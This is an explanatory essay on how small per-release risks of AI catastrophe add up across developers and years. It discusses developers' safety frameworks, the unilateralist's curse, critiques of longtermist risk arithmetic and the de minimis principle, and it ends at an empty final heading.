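# Small contributions to catastrophic AI risk and how they add up

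## What it means for small risks to add up

Companies that build advanced AI make many decisions that may each carry some chance of catastrophe, meaning an outcome that kills a very large number of people or permanently wrecks civilisation. The chance from any single decision may be so small that ignoring it seems reasonable. But the cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe across all the companies, decisions and years, can still be large. Nuclear regulators and moral philosophers faced versions of this problem before AI developers did.

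Take a toy case with invented numbers. Five developers each release four models a year. Every release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. All five follow a safety rule that tells them to ignore risks below 1 in 10,000, so every release passes with a factor of ten to spare. What do fifty years of this amount to? Twenty releases a year make 1,000 releases, and the cumulative risk comes to about 1 per cent. (The exact figure is 0.995 per cent if the releases are independent, since one subtracts from 1 the chance that all 1,000 go well.)

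In the first year, the five developers together run a risk of about 1 in 5,000, already twice the rule's limit for a single release. One developer alone reaches that limit, 1 in 10,000, with its tenth release, halfway through its third year. Nobody breaks the rule, because it applies to each release separately and does not cap the total. If every release had come in just under the limit, the risk over the same fifty years would be about 9.5 per cent, and more developers or a faster schedule would increase it.

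The 1,000 releases come from five developers each making four releases a year for fifty years, so the risk accumulates across actors, decisions and years. Adding it up across all three gives 1 per cent, but a developer that counts only its own releases over the fifty years gets 0.2 per cent, and a regulator who counts every developer's releases for a single year gets 0.02 per cent.

Real decisions are more complicated than the toy case. Research and internal use can be risky too, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. A model also continues to pose risk for as long as people use it, whereas the toy case counts each release's whole risk once. One model may be dangerous in several ways, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues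 (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that developers tend to accept or reject such risks one by one, often without any stated method for judging them together.

### Probabilities, lines and baselines

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely something is, so 1 in 100,000 is 0.00001. Nuclear engineers can often base these numbers on records of how often components have failed, but no comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. Most estimates in this field are qualitative, and the numerical ones often rest on expert consultation, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 1 in 100,000 in the toy case is therefore an assumption, and nobody can currently measure its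 equivalent for a real model.

A risk threshold is a level of risk at which a rule requires somebody to act, for instance by adding safeguards or stopping. Older industries set numerical thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year counts as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable".

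The lower British figure comes close to a de minimis line, which is a level of risk below which a decision-maker or regulator treats the risk as not worth counting. The toy rule draws a de minimis line too, at 1 in 10,000, but a cruder one. It applies per release, with no unit of time in it, so a developer that releases twice as often doubles its yearly risk without getting any closer to the line. (The British figures have a gap of their own: they apply per plant, and do not by themselves limit the number of plants.)

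Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model or developer poses. Marginal risk is what the model or developer adds to some baseline, such as the technology of 2023 or the models already on the market. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses a new model to cause a catastrophe, but in nine out of ten of those cases an older model would have worked just as well. The new model's absolute risk is 1 in 10,000, and its marginal risk, measured against the older model, is 1 in 100,000. In the toy case the two are equal because each release adds a separate danger.

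There is also no agreement on how bad an outcome has to be to count as catastrophic. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the safety policies of AI developers, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026). The threshold in OpenAI's policy is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. An accident that killed 200 people would count only under California's definition. Anyone adding probabilities from different sources therefore has to check first that the sources define catastrophe the same way.

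### What developers' safety frameworks contain

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic issued the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, says that this framework matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

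By December 2025, twelve companies had each published a framework. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
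| Security of model weights | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a model because safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop developing a model for the same reason | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
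| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How it revises the policy | 12 |

The core of a typical framework is a rule that if tests find a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, one threshold in Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is the ability to give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI may not release a model that crosses this threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be.

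That is typical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None stated a tolerance for risk in terms of both severity and probability. OpenAI came nearer than most by putting numbers on severe harm, but it did not state what probability of that harm it would accept. The numbers that do appear in frameworks mostly measure something else. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, for instance, measures speed and involves a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

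The frameworks have changed since that count. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own by August, after its model Astra came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But the numbers are generally still missing. Jackson and colleagues, writing in September 2026, describe developers' thresholds as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based" and point out that capability tests do not establish how likely or severe harm would be. Regulators have mostly followed the developers' approach. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers are asked to define measurable risk tiers by capability, and estimating the risk itself is optional.

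So no real developer applies the toy rule as such, but small risks can get through a capability-based framework at two points. A model that stays below every capability threshold needs none of the safeguards that the thresholds trigger, whatever small risk it carries. A model that crosses a threshold gets safeguards, and the developer then treats whatever risk remains as small enough. The developer doesn't have to add the risk to a running total in either case. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, recognises part of this problem as "risk creep", in which several models that each add too little to cross a threshold for new risk may together add a great deal. The Forum doesn't estimate how large the effect has been so far.

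### The argument in steps

The reasoning that gets from harmless releases to an alarming total is short:

1. Each release carries a risk below the line.
2. A decision-maker may ignore a risk that is below the line.
3. So each developer may go ahead with each release.
4. Yet the releases together carry a risk that nobody would permit.

All four statements look plausible in the toy case, and they sit badly together. The replies differ in which of them they reject.

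Some critics object to step 1 because it depends on someone's choice of what to count as one contribution. Ten of the toy releases, counted as a single programme, reach the line exactly. One can also divide a programme that is over the line into parts that each fall under it. The choice of baseline has a similar effect, since a developer will usually report a smaller number for marginal risk than for absolute risk. A more basic doubt is that nobody can show that a real model's release is below the line without a trustworthy estimate of its risk.

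Others reject step 2. If catastrophe means the death of everyone alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of it amounts to about 80,000 expected deaths per release, and it is hard to see why anyone may ignore that. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued similarly, using cases of tiny chances and imperceptible harms. A milder reply keeps a threshold below which risks may be ignored, but sets it according to the number of contributions. To keep the combined risk of 1,000 releases to 1 in 10,000, each could carry a risk of no more than 1 in 10 million.

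One can also accept both premises and deny that step 3 follows. Even if a developer is allowed to leave a tiny risk out of its calculations, perhaps it still does wrong by releasing, because it knowingly takes part in something that is dangerous as a whole. Philosophers discuss the idea that more matters than the size of one's own contribution under the heading of complicity.

Some people also doubt step 4. A person who expects enormous benefits from AI might knowingly accept a 1 per cent risk over fifty years. Someone else might think that figure overstates the risk, because safeguards will improve and later releases will be less risky than early ones. Neither position is absurd, but both need an argument about the total risk, which a rule for judging releases one at a time cannot provide.

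Finally, one can accept all four steps, because they contradict each other only under the further assumption that a course of action is permissible whenever each of its steps is permissible on its own. Any one of twenty people may step into a lift that holds ten, but it does not follow that all twenty may. Without that assumption, the natural conclusion is that the total needs its own limit, in addition to any rule for single releases.

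### The total and the individual

The argument conflates the question of whether the total risk is acceptable with the question of what a particular contributor may do. People easily mistake an answer to either question for an answer to the other.

Suppose everyone agrees that 0.5 per cent is the most risk they would tolerate over the fifty years. The total in the toy example is then twice the limit, but this doesn't show that any particular release was unacceptable. Developers could meet the limit by cancelling half the releases or by making all 1,000 half as risky, or one developer could leave the field while the rest make smaller cuts. The limit alone doesn't determine which of these should happen. Some releases might lower the total, such as a model that helps defenders find flaws in software before attackers do. A developer may also argue that a competitor would release an equivalent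 model anyway. If that argument is sound, it matters for judging the developer's own conduct, but the total risk is still 1 per cent.

The inference fails in the other direction too. The total risk could be tiny, say one in a million over fifty years, with nearly all of it coming from one developer that skipped an inexpensive safeguard. The world would be safe enough by most standards, but the developer's conduct would still be open to objection because it imposed a risk on everybody else that it could easily have removed.

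Anthropic's current policy separates the two questions more openly than most. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if a careful one paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe. The policy therefore has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide list unilaterally. For the total risk, it looks mainly to outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers.

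This is a reasonable account of what one company can achieve alone, but it leaves no one responsible for the total risk until such bodies exist. If all five developers in the toy case adopted the same position, each could keep all its promises and the cumulative risk would still be about 1 per cent.

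## How small probabilities compound

A release that carries a chance p of catastrophe goes well with a chance of 1 − p. If releases are independent, so that the fate of one has no bearing on the others, two of them both go well with a chance of (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n of them all go well with a chance of (1 − p)^n. The cumulative risk is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For small risks, multiplying p by n approximates the combined risk. In the toy case, np is 1 per cent and the exact figure is 0.995 per cent. The approximation is always too high because it counts twice any future in which two releases would both have gone wrong, and the error grows with np. When np is 0.1, the approximation is too high by about a twentieth. When np is 1, it gives 100 per cent, while the true figure is about 63 per cent. Above that, it gives probabilities greater than 100 per cent.

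Years compound in the same way as releases:

| Risk per year | Over a century, by the shortcut | Over a century, exactly | Over 1,000 years, exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% | 99.996% |

If the risk differs from year to year, the chance of getting through the whole period is the product of the chances of getting through each year. As long as the total risk stays small, it nearly equals the sum of the yearly risks.

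### Estimates and the periods they cover

People who worry about AI often give their estimate of the chance of catastrophe as a single number, known informally as p(doom). Suppose three of them each say 10 per cent, but the first means within ten years, the second means within a hundred, and the third gives no date. At a constant rate, the first person's estimate is about 1 per cent a year and the second's is about 0.1 per cent, a tenfold difference. If the first person's rate continued for a century, the cumulative risk would be about 65 per cent. The third person's estimate can't be converted to an annual rate because it has no time period.

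The same thing happens with published estimates. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad collects three that run to 2100, from the astronomer Martin Rees, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, and the philosopher Toby Ord. The last column of the table shows each as a constant yearly rate, starting from the year of the estimate.

| Estimate | Outcome | Chance by 2100 | Equivalent rate per year |
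|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Collapse of civilisation | 50% | 0.71% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 (median) | Human extinction | 19% | 0.23% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 | 0.23% |

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential. Ord's figure and the conference's imply the same yearly rate, and his is lower only because it covers a period twelve years shorter. Rees's figure is for a milder outcome, so one would expect it to be higher.

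Other estimates are yearly rates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses an annual extinction risk of 0.00016 per cent from superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting, and 0.00385 per cent from experts in the relevant fields. Ord's 1 in 6 is about 100,000 times the superforecasters' figure, but a factor of about 73 comes from comparing eighty years with one. Converted to a yearly rate, Ord's estimate is still about 1,400 times higher. None of these figures is for AI alone, and the three that run to 2100 all predate the current generation of AI models.

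### When the rate changes

Converting an estimate to a yearly rate in this way assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Any constant rate above zero makes catastrophe practically certain over a long enough period. If the rate falls over time, there can be a real chance that catastrophe never happens.

Suppose the rate is 1 per cent a year for the first decade, 0.5 per cent for the second, and half as much again in every later decade. By the shortcut, the decades contribute 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, which can never add up to more than 20 per cent. The exact cumulative risk, for all time, is about 18 per cent, and more than half of it falls in the first ten years. (If the rate declines smoothly instead of in steps, the total is about 13 per cent.)

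A falling annual risk of catastrophe leaves a lasting chance of survival only if it falls fast enough. If the risk is 1 in 101 in the first year, 1 in 102 in the second, 1 in 103 in the third, and so on, the chance of having survived is 50 per cent after 100 years and 10 per cent after 900, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

Anyone who thinks the risk is high now but still hopes for a very long future has to expect the risk to drop steeply. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and traces it to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The hypothesis is that humanity gained the technology to destroy itself before learning to manage it, so the risk will stay high for some centuries and then fall to a low level if people survive that long.

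Humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of getting through two centuries and an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten. How low the risk falls afterwards also matters. A later risk of 1 per cent a century gives survivors about 100 more centuries on average, while a risk of one in a million a century gives them about a million. *High risk, low reward* concludes that the hypothesis that a dangerous period will give way to a much safer one lacks good support.

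### Whether faster progress lowers the total

If the danger is temporary, perhaps people should try to get through it quickly. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this idea. They add up the hazard rate over all future time to get a total, X, and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). In the example where the rate halves in steps, X is 0.2, so the chance of survival is about 82 per cent.

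In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and civilisation has to pass through every level. Suppose the dangerous levels carry a risk of 1 per cent a year and take fifty years to cross, and the levels after them are safe. The cumulative risk is 39 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the crossing takes twenty-five years and the cumulative risk is 22 per cent. People living through the speed-up might see the hazard rate rise sooner and conclude that faster progress was making the future more dangerous, even though the total risk had fallen. If no safe level exists, catastrophe is eventually certain at either speed.

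Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a second version of their model to explain why the world might eventually become safe. In this version, every new technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption is worth less to them, and they have more to lose. They therefore give up more consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises at first and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have described a similar one for pollution. In a December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

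The argument depends on everything speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while risky technology accelerates, and the acceleration turns some chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Faster AI development alone could be such a case if research on controlling AI and the laws that govern it don't keep up. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligent AI gives researchers longer to make it safe but also prolongs exposure to other dangers that it might have removed. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined.

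*The Returns to Science* finds a similar trade-off for science as a whole. A programme that speeds science up by a year adds a year of exposure to dangerous technology, and to make up for that, it would also have to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2 per cent. Growth can also be dangerous in itself. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard rate rises with consumption unless somebody acts to reduce it. If the enjoyment people get from extra consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer, a planner in that scenario tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast the growth.

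Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which lasts as long as the world stays at a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, while switching on an AI system whose effects are unknown but immediate poses a transition risk. In the simplest model of transition risk, each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and pulling faster does not change the total risk. In the toy case, the same 1,000 releases squeezed into twenty-five years would still carry a cumulative risk of about 1 per cent, and only releasing fewer or safer models would lower it.

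A commenter in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that standing still might be better if risk is low today and the coming peak is very high. Standing still is eventually fatal in the model, but it can take a long time. At a constant risk of 0.01 per cent a year, the cumulative risk takes about 5,000 years to reach 40 per cent, roughly the risk of the fifty-year crossing. The case for speed seems strongest when new technology could remove dangers that already exist, and weakest when the new technology is itself the danger, as people fear with advanced AI.

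### Shared flaws and separate flaws

The compounding formula also assumes that the risks are independent, which is probably wrong for AI. Developers train similar models by similar methods, so whatever makes one model dangerous may well be in the others too.

Suppose all 1,000 releases in the toy example share the same possible flaw. There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the flaw is real, in which case every release is catastrophic. Otherwise, every release is safe. Each release still carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, as before. But the cumulative risk is now also 1 in 100,000, about a thousandth of the figure for independent releases, because if the first release is safe, the other 999 are too.

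Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the common method is unsound, and that if it is, each release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk per release is again 1 in 100,000. But if the method is unsound, 1,000 releases make a catastrophe almost certain, so the cumulative risk is about 0.1 per cent. The same risk per release can therefore produce a total of 0.001, 0.1 or 1 per cent, depending on how the risks depend on one another. Without knowing that, one can say only that the total is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of them all.

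A hundred safe releases don't change the estimated risk of the next one if the releases are independent and their risk is known. But if the risk comes from a method that may be unsound, they are evidence that the method is sound. In the last example, they reduce the chance that it is unsound by almost two-thirds.

Shared flaws can still do harm. If a catastrophe would kill thousands of people and could happen more than once, a shared flaw makes it less likely that any catastrophe happens but more likely that many happen together, and the expected number of deaths stays the same. The lower overall chance of catastrophe is a real gain only for an outcome that can happen just once, such as extinction. AI risks may also depend on each other in different ways. A fault in a common training method could affect every developer at once, whereas theft of a model depends more on the security of one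 company.

### What a third developer adds

Adding probabilities gives badly wrong results when they are large. Suppose three developers are each 80 per cent likely to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and 90 per cent of such systems would do so. Suppose also that the first such system either kills everyone or is safe and prevents dangerous ones from appearing later.

Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building a dangerous AI system, and the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent if at least one succeeds. The chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2 per cent. Multiplying that by 90 per cent gives a total risk of 89.28 per cent. The total is 86.4 per cent with two developers and 72 per cent with one. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, although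 the same developer working alone would have created a risk of 72 per cent.

Each of the three developers can truthfully call itself the third, because the risk falls by only 2.88 points if it alone drops out. The three marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, leaving more than 80 points of the total that no developer's marginal risk includes. Those points disappear only if several developers stop. Philosophers call such harm overdetermined, meaning that it would happen even if any one contributor held back, and they disagree about how this affects each contributor's responsibility.

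This effect is much weaker when the risks are small. If three developers each pose an independent risk of 1 per cent, the total is 2.97 per cent, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. In the toy case, then, a developer can't claim that the others' risks make its own contribution negligible. To make that claim, it would need to show that the others' releases pose the same danger as its own, or that the total risk is already very high. The example also assumes that each developer's risk is fixed, but a third competitor might make the other two hurry and spend less on safety, in which case its arrival would add more than 2.88 points.

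### The most optimistic developer decides

So far p has been a known number, but in reality developers have to estimate it. When each is free to act on its own estimate, the group goes ahead too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several agents can each take a step that would affect everybody. They all want what is best for everybody, and each estimates the step's value. The estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to make them too high as too low. A harmful step still happens if even one agent overestimates its value badly enough, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic agent.

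The compounding formula applies here too, with p being the chance that a given agent wrongly judges the step to be beneficial. In one of their cases, the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), so each agent has about a 16 per cent chance of getting it wrong. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with twenty. These figures assume that no agent is selfish or reckless. The risk would presumably be higher if a developer profited from releasing its AI model.

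Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own estimate would suggest. The agents can share their evidence, or each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, while four agents should each wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. The drawback is that a group in which anyone can block a step has the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member decides. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle.

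The curse is weaker when developers make the same mistakes. If they rely on the same tests, they may all be too optimistic about the same model, so extra developers add few new chances of error. But where their judgements differ, released models will disproportionately be those whose risk a developer has underestimated. Putting developers' estimates into the compounding formula would then give too low a total, even if those estimates were right on average.

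### Thorstad's objection to cumulative risk

Compounding over very long periods can mislead in the other direction. Longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously, often argue that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth a great deal. In a well-known 2013 calculation, Bostrom supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which gives about 10^16 future lives. Cutting extinction risk by one-millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, is then worth 100 million lives on average.

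Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the 10^−8 has to be a cut in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Such a cut leaves humanity with at least a 10^−8 chance of surviving all ten million centuries, which would require lowering the risk per century to about 1.6 in a million. (The formula gives a figure closer to 1.8 in a million, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, about a hundred thousand times higher. The seemingly tiny cut therefore requires an enormous fall in risk per century, and most of that fall would have to happen in centuries that people alive today can hardly affect.

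A second mistake, in Thorstad's view, is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything other than the threat being reduced. Somebody who prevents an engineered pandemic saves the far future only if nothing else destroys it afterwards. At a constant 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect about four more centuries on average, however many the planet could support. Thorstad applies this to an earlier estimate for a $250 billion programme that would reduce biological risk by 1 per cent. In the most favourable of three models, the original cost was between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20 per cent a century it rises to between $50 and $200, and if the programme affects only the present century, to between $250 and $1,000. (A third mistake, he argues, is to overestimate how many people will live in the future.)

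Thorstad's critics mostly rely on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will later fall sharply. The reply *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that one could reasonably give a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something, such as a benevolent superintelligent AI or the settlement of space, will secure humanity's long-term survival. If there is a 5 per cent chance that risk falls to one in a million per century after two more centuries at 20 per cent, that chance alone adds about 32,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with the four it would have at a constant 20 per cent. Thorstad can answer that the 5 per cent needs evidence, and the result does depend almost entirely on it, since a chance of one in a million would add less than a single century. The critics seem right that showing the hypothesis to be unlikely isn't enough to dismiss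 it, but they still need to give a reason for preferring 5 per cent to some far smaller number.

This dispute matters much less than it may seem to for limits on the total risk from AI. Thorstad's period risk covers every source of danger over a century, so a cap on the combined risk from all developers over fifty years limits period risk in his sense, which people alive today can affect. His argument also concerns the value of the far future, so it doesn't weaken the case for a limit that protects people already alive. Their deaths would be just as bad even if humanity were going to die out a few centuries later.

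Background risk also matters little over such short periods. If everything else carries a 20 per cent risk this century, halving a 1 per cent risk from AI raises the chance of surviving the century by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if there were no other risks. His criticism does count against a limit set over thousands of years, which nobody could enforce. But a limit for one period is not enough on its own for long-term survival, because a cap of 1 per cent a century, even if never exceeded, allows a cumulative risk of 63 per cent over a hundred centuries.

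## De minimis lines and what counts as one risk

Under the rule in the toy case, developers should ignore any release with a risk below 1 in 10,000, but "ignore" can mean several things. A developer might treat the small probability as zero when deciding whether to release, which philosophers call discounting. A regulator might accept that the risk is real but leave it unregulated to save effort for larger ones, which could be called screening. Or someone might think it morally permissible to impose such a small risk on other people. Writers use "de minimis", from a legal maxim about trifles, for all three, although a good reason for one may be no reason for another.

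### Why anyone would ignore a small risk

The case for discounting rests on puzzles in which minute probabilities take over a decision. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him, by magic, with a thousand quadrillion happy days of life. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But standard decision theory recommends multiplying each possible gain by its probability, and the stranger can keep raising the promise until the sum favours paying. If Pascal treats such chances as zero, he keeps his wallet. (He may not need to. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer an escape within standard decision theory, modelled on the old reply to Pascal's Wager that there are many possible gods to bet on.)

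*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects several proposed thresholds below which a probability is small enough to ignore. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he would neglect the chance of fifty tails in a row. Monton thinks people ought to discount tiny probabilities, while N. J. J. Smith defends the weaker view that they may.

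Buffon's line matches the one in the toy case, and it already depends on a choice of unit, which is one day. If his 56-year-old ignores the risk every day for a year, at the same daily rate, he ignores a 3.6 per cent chance of dying.

A more ordinary justification for screening is that attention is limited. Almost any food might raise the risk of cancer by some tiny amount, and a law against all such foods would ban almost everything we eat. *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* (Hiller 2023) argues that people have to rely on rules of thumb. If it is reasonable to disregard one detail, it is usually reasonable to disregard others that matter no more. Hiller adds that this reasoning fails when someone uses it so often that the disregarded details together matter, and he doesn't think it lets drivers ignore their emissions.

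The moral version appeals to people who believe in absolute duties. If killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the benefits, then driving to work looks wrong too, because it carries some chance of killing a pedestrian. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes discounting as one way to avoid this result, since it allows sufficiently small risks of violating a duty but forbids large ones.

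None of this is the same as accepting a risk. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects for a large benefit, but only after weighing it, whereas a de minimis risk never enters the deliberation. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, insist on this difference. They also go through several places to draw the line:

- **The natural rate.** Some people would ignore a man-made risk no larger than the natural risk of the same kind. But natural risks can be serious, as with radon, and some dangers have no natural rate at all.
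- **The limit of detection.** Others would ignore a risk if nobody could establish afterwards whether it had done harm. But detection depends on the background. A substance that raises the risk of death from 0 to 0.5 per cent leaves identifiable victims, while one that raises it from 10 to 10.5 per cent does not, although the added risk is the same.
- **A number.** An exact figure is arbitrary, so the philosopher Martin Peterson settles for a vague one.

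Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague number has to depend on how many people are at risk. Peterson treats a lifetime risk of one in a trillion as clearly negligible, but in a population of 10^20 it would kill about 100 million people.

### The individuation objection

Suppose everyone agrees on a number. There is still the question of what to compare with it. The objection goes like this:

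1. A de minimis line applies to one risk at a time.
2. Nothing in the world fixes where one risk ends and the next begins, so anyone can describe a large risk as many small ones.
3. The description makes no difference to how likely or how bad the outcome is.
4. So the same total can be above the line or below it, depending only on the description.

Suppose a developer plans to run a model for a hundred weeks and ignores risks below 1 in 10,000. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe during that time, spread evenly over the weeks.

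| Description | Number of parts | Risk of each part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Counts |
| Ten-week blocks | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | Just counts |
| Single weeks | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored |

The hundred weekly risks add up to exactly 1 in 1,000, because a first catastrophe can happen in only one of the weeks. Yet a developer that switches from ten-week blocks to single weeks goes from counting all of the risk to counting none of it. It could just as well divide the risk by cause, country or victim. Here the developer makes only one decision, whereas the toy case at least involved 1,000 separate releases.

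Kosonen gives an extreme example of this in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic between one and two in the afternoon on 4 January 2055 is tiny, and so is the chance for the following hour. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over a century comes to about 1 in 5 million per hour, far below Buffon's and Condorcet's lines. Monton's line is much lower, but the risk over nine microseconds would fall below it. Kosonen thinks it would be mad to ignore the risk on these grounds, but she argues that the simplest form of discounting has trouble ruling this out.

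Barrington has a case that causes trouble for one natural reply, which is to forbid silly descriptions, for instance by counting two outcomes as the same whenever they are equally good or bad. Two military commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 4 in 1,000 chance of malfunctioning, and both ignore risks below 3 in 1,000. If the first missile malfunctions, it hits a building with 100 civilians inside. If the second malfunctions, it hits one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other, and the chance of hitting each is 2 in 1,000. The first commander must not fire, but the second may, because each of the second missile's two risks is below the threshold. These descriptions aren't tendentious, since 99 deaths and 101 deaths are different outcomes. The death tolls of AI catastrophes would presumably vary far more than that, so the risk of "a catastrophe" would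 split into small risks without anyone trying to divide it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson divide the risk among groups of people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chemical gives each person a 1 in a million chance of death. In a town of 5,000, the chance that it kills anyone is about 0.5 per cent, and the council might ignore the chemical on the principle that a risk of one in a million per resident is trivial. If a thousand such towns apply the same principle, the chance of at least one death among them is over 99 per cent.

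The alternative is to judge the whole population over time. But a regulator would then have to consider the long-run effects of this chemical together with every other one companies may later introduce. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle is either unacceptable or unusable. They say the same applies to a line for expected harm, meaning probability times severity, so giving catastrophes extra weight doesn't solve the problem. Aven and Seif answer that the principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) quote this claim and dispute it in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

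Dividing a risk among its potential victims also affects whether imposing it on them seems permissible. Some moral theories measure each person's claim to protection by the risk to that person alone, so when a danger is spread over millions of people, each has only a very weak claim. Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that people should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many rather than a certain harm of the same kind to a few. If he is right, a low risk per person isn't enough to show that imposing a danger is permissible.

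### Safeguards that cost nothing

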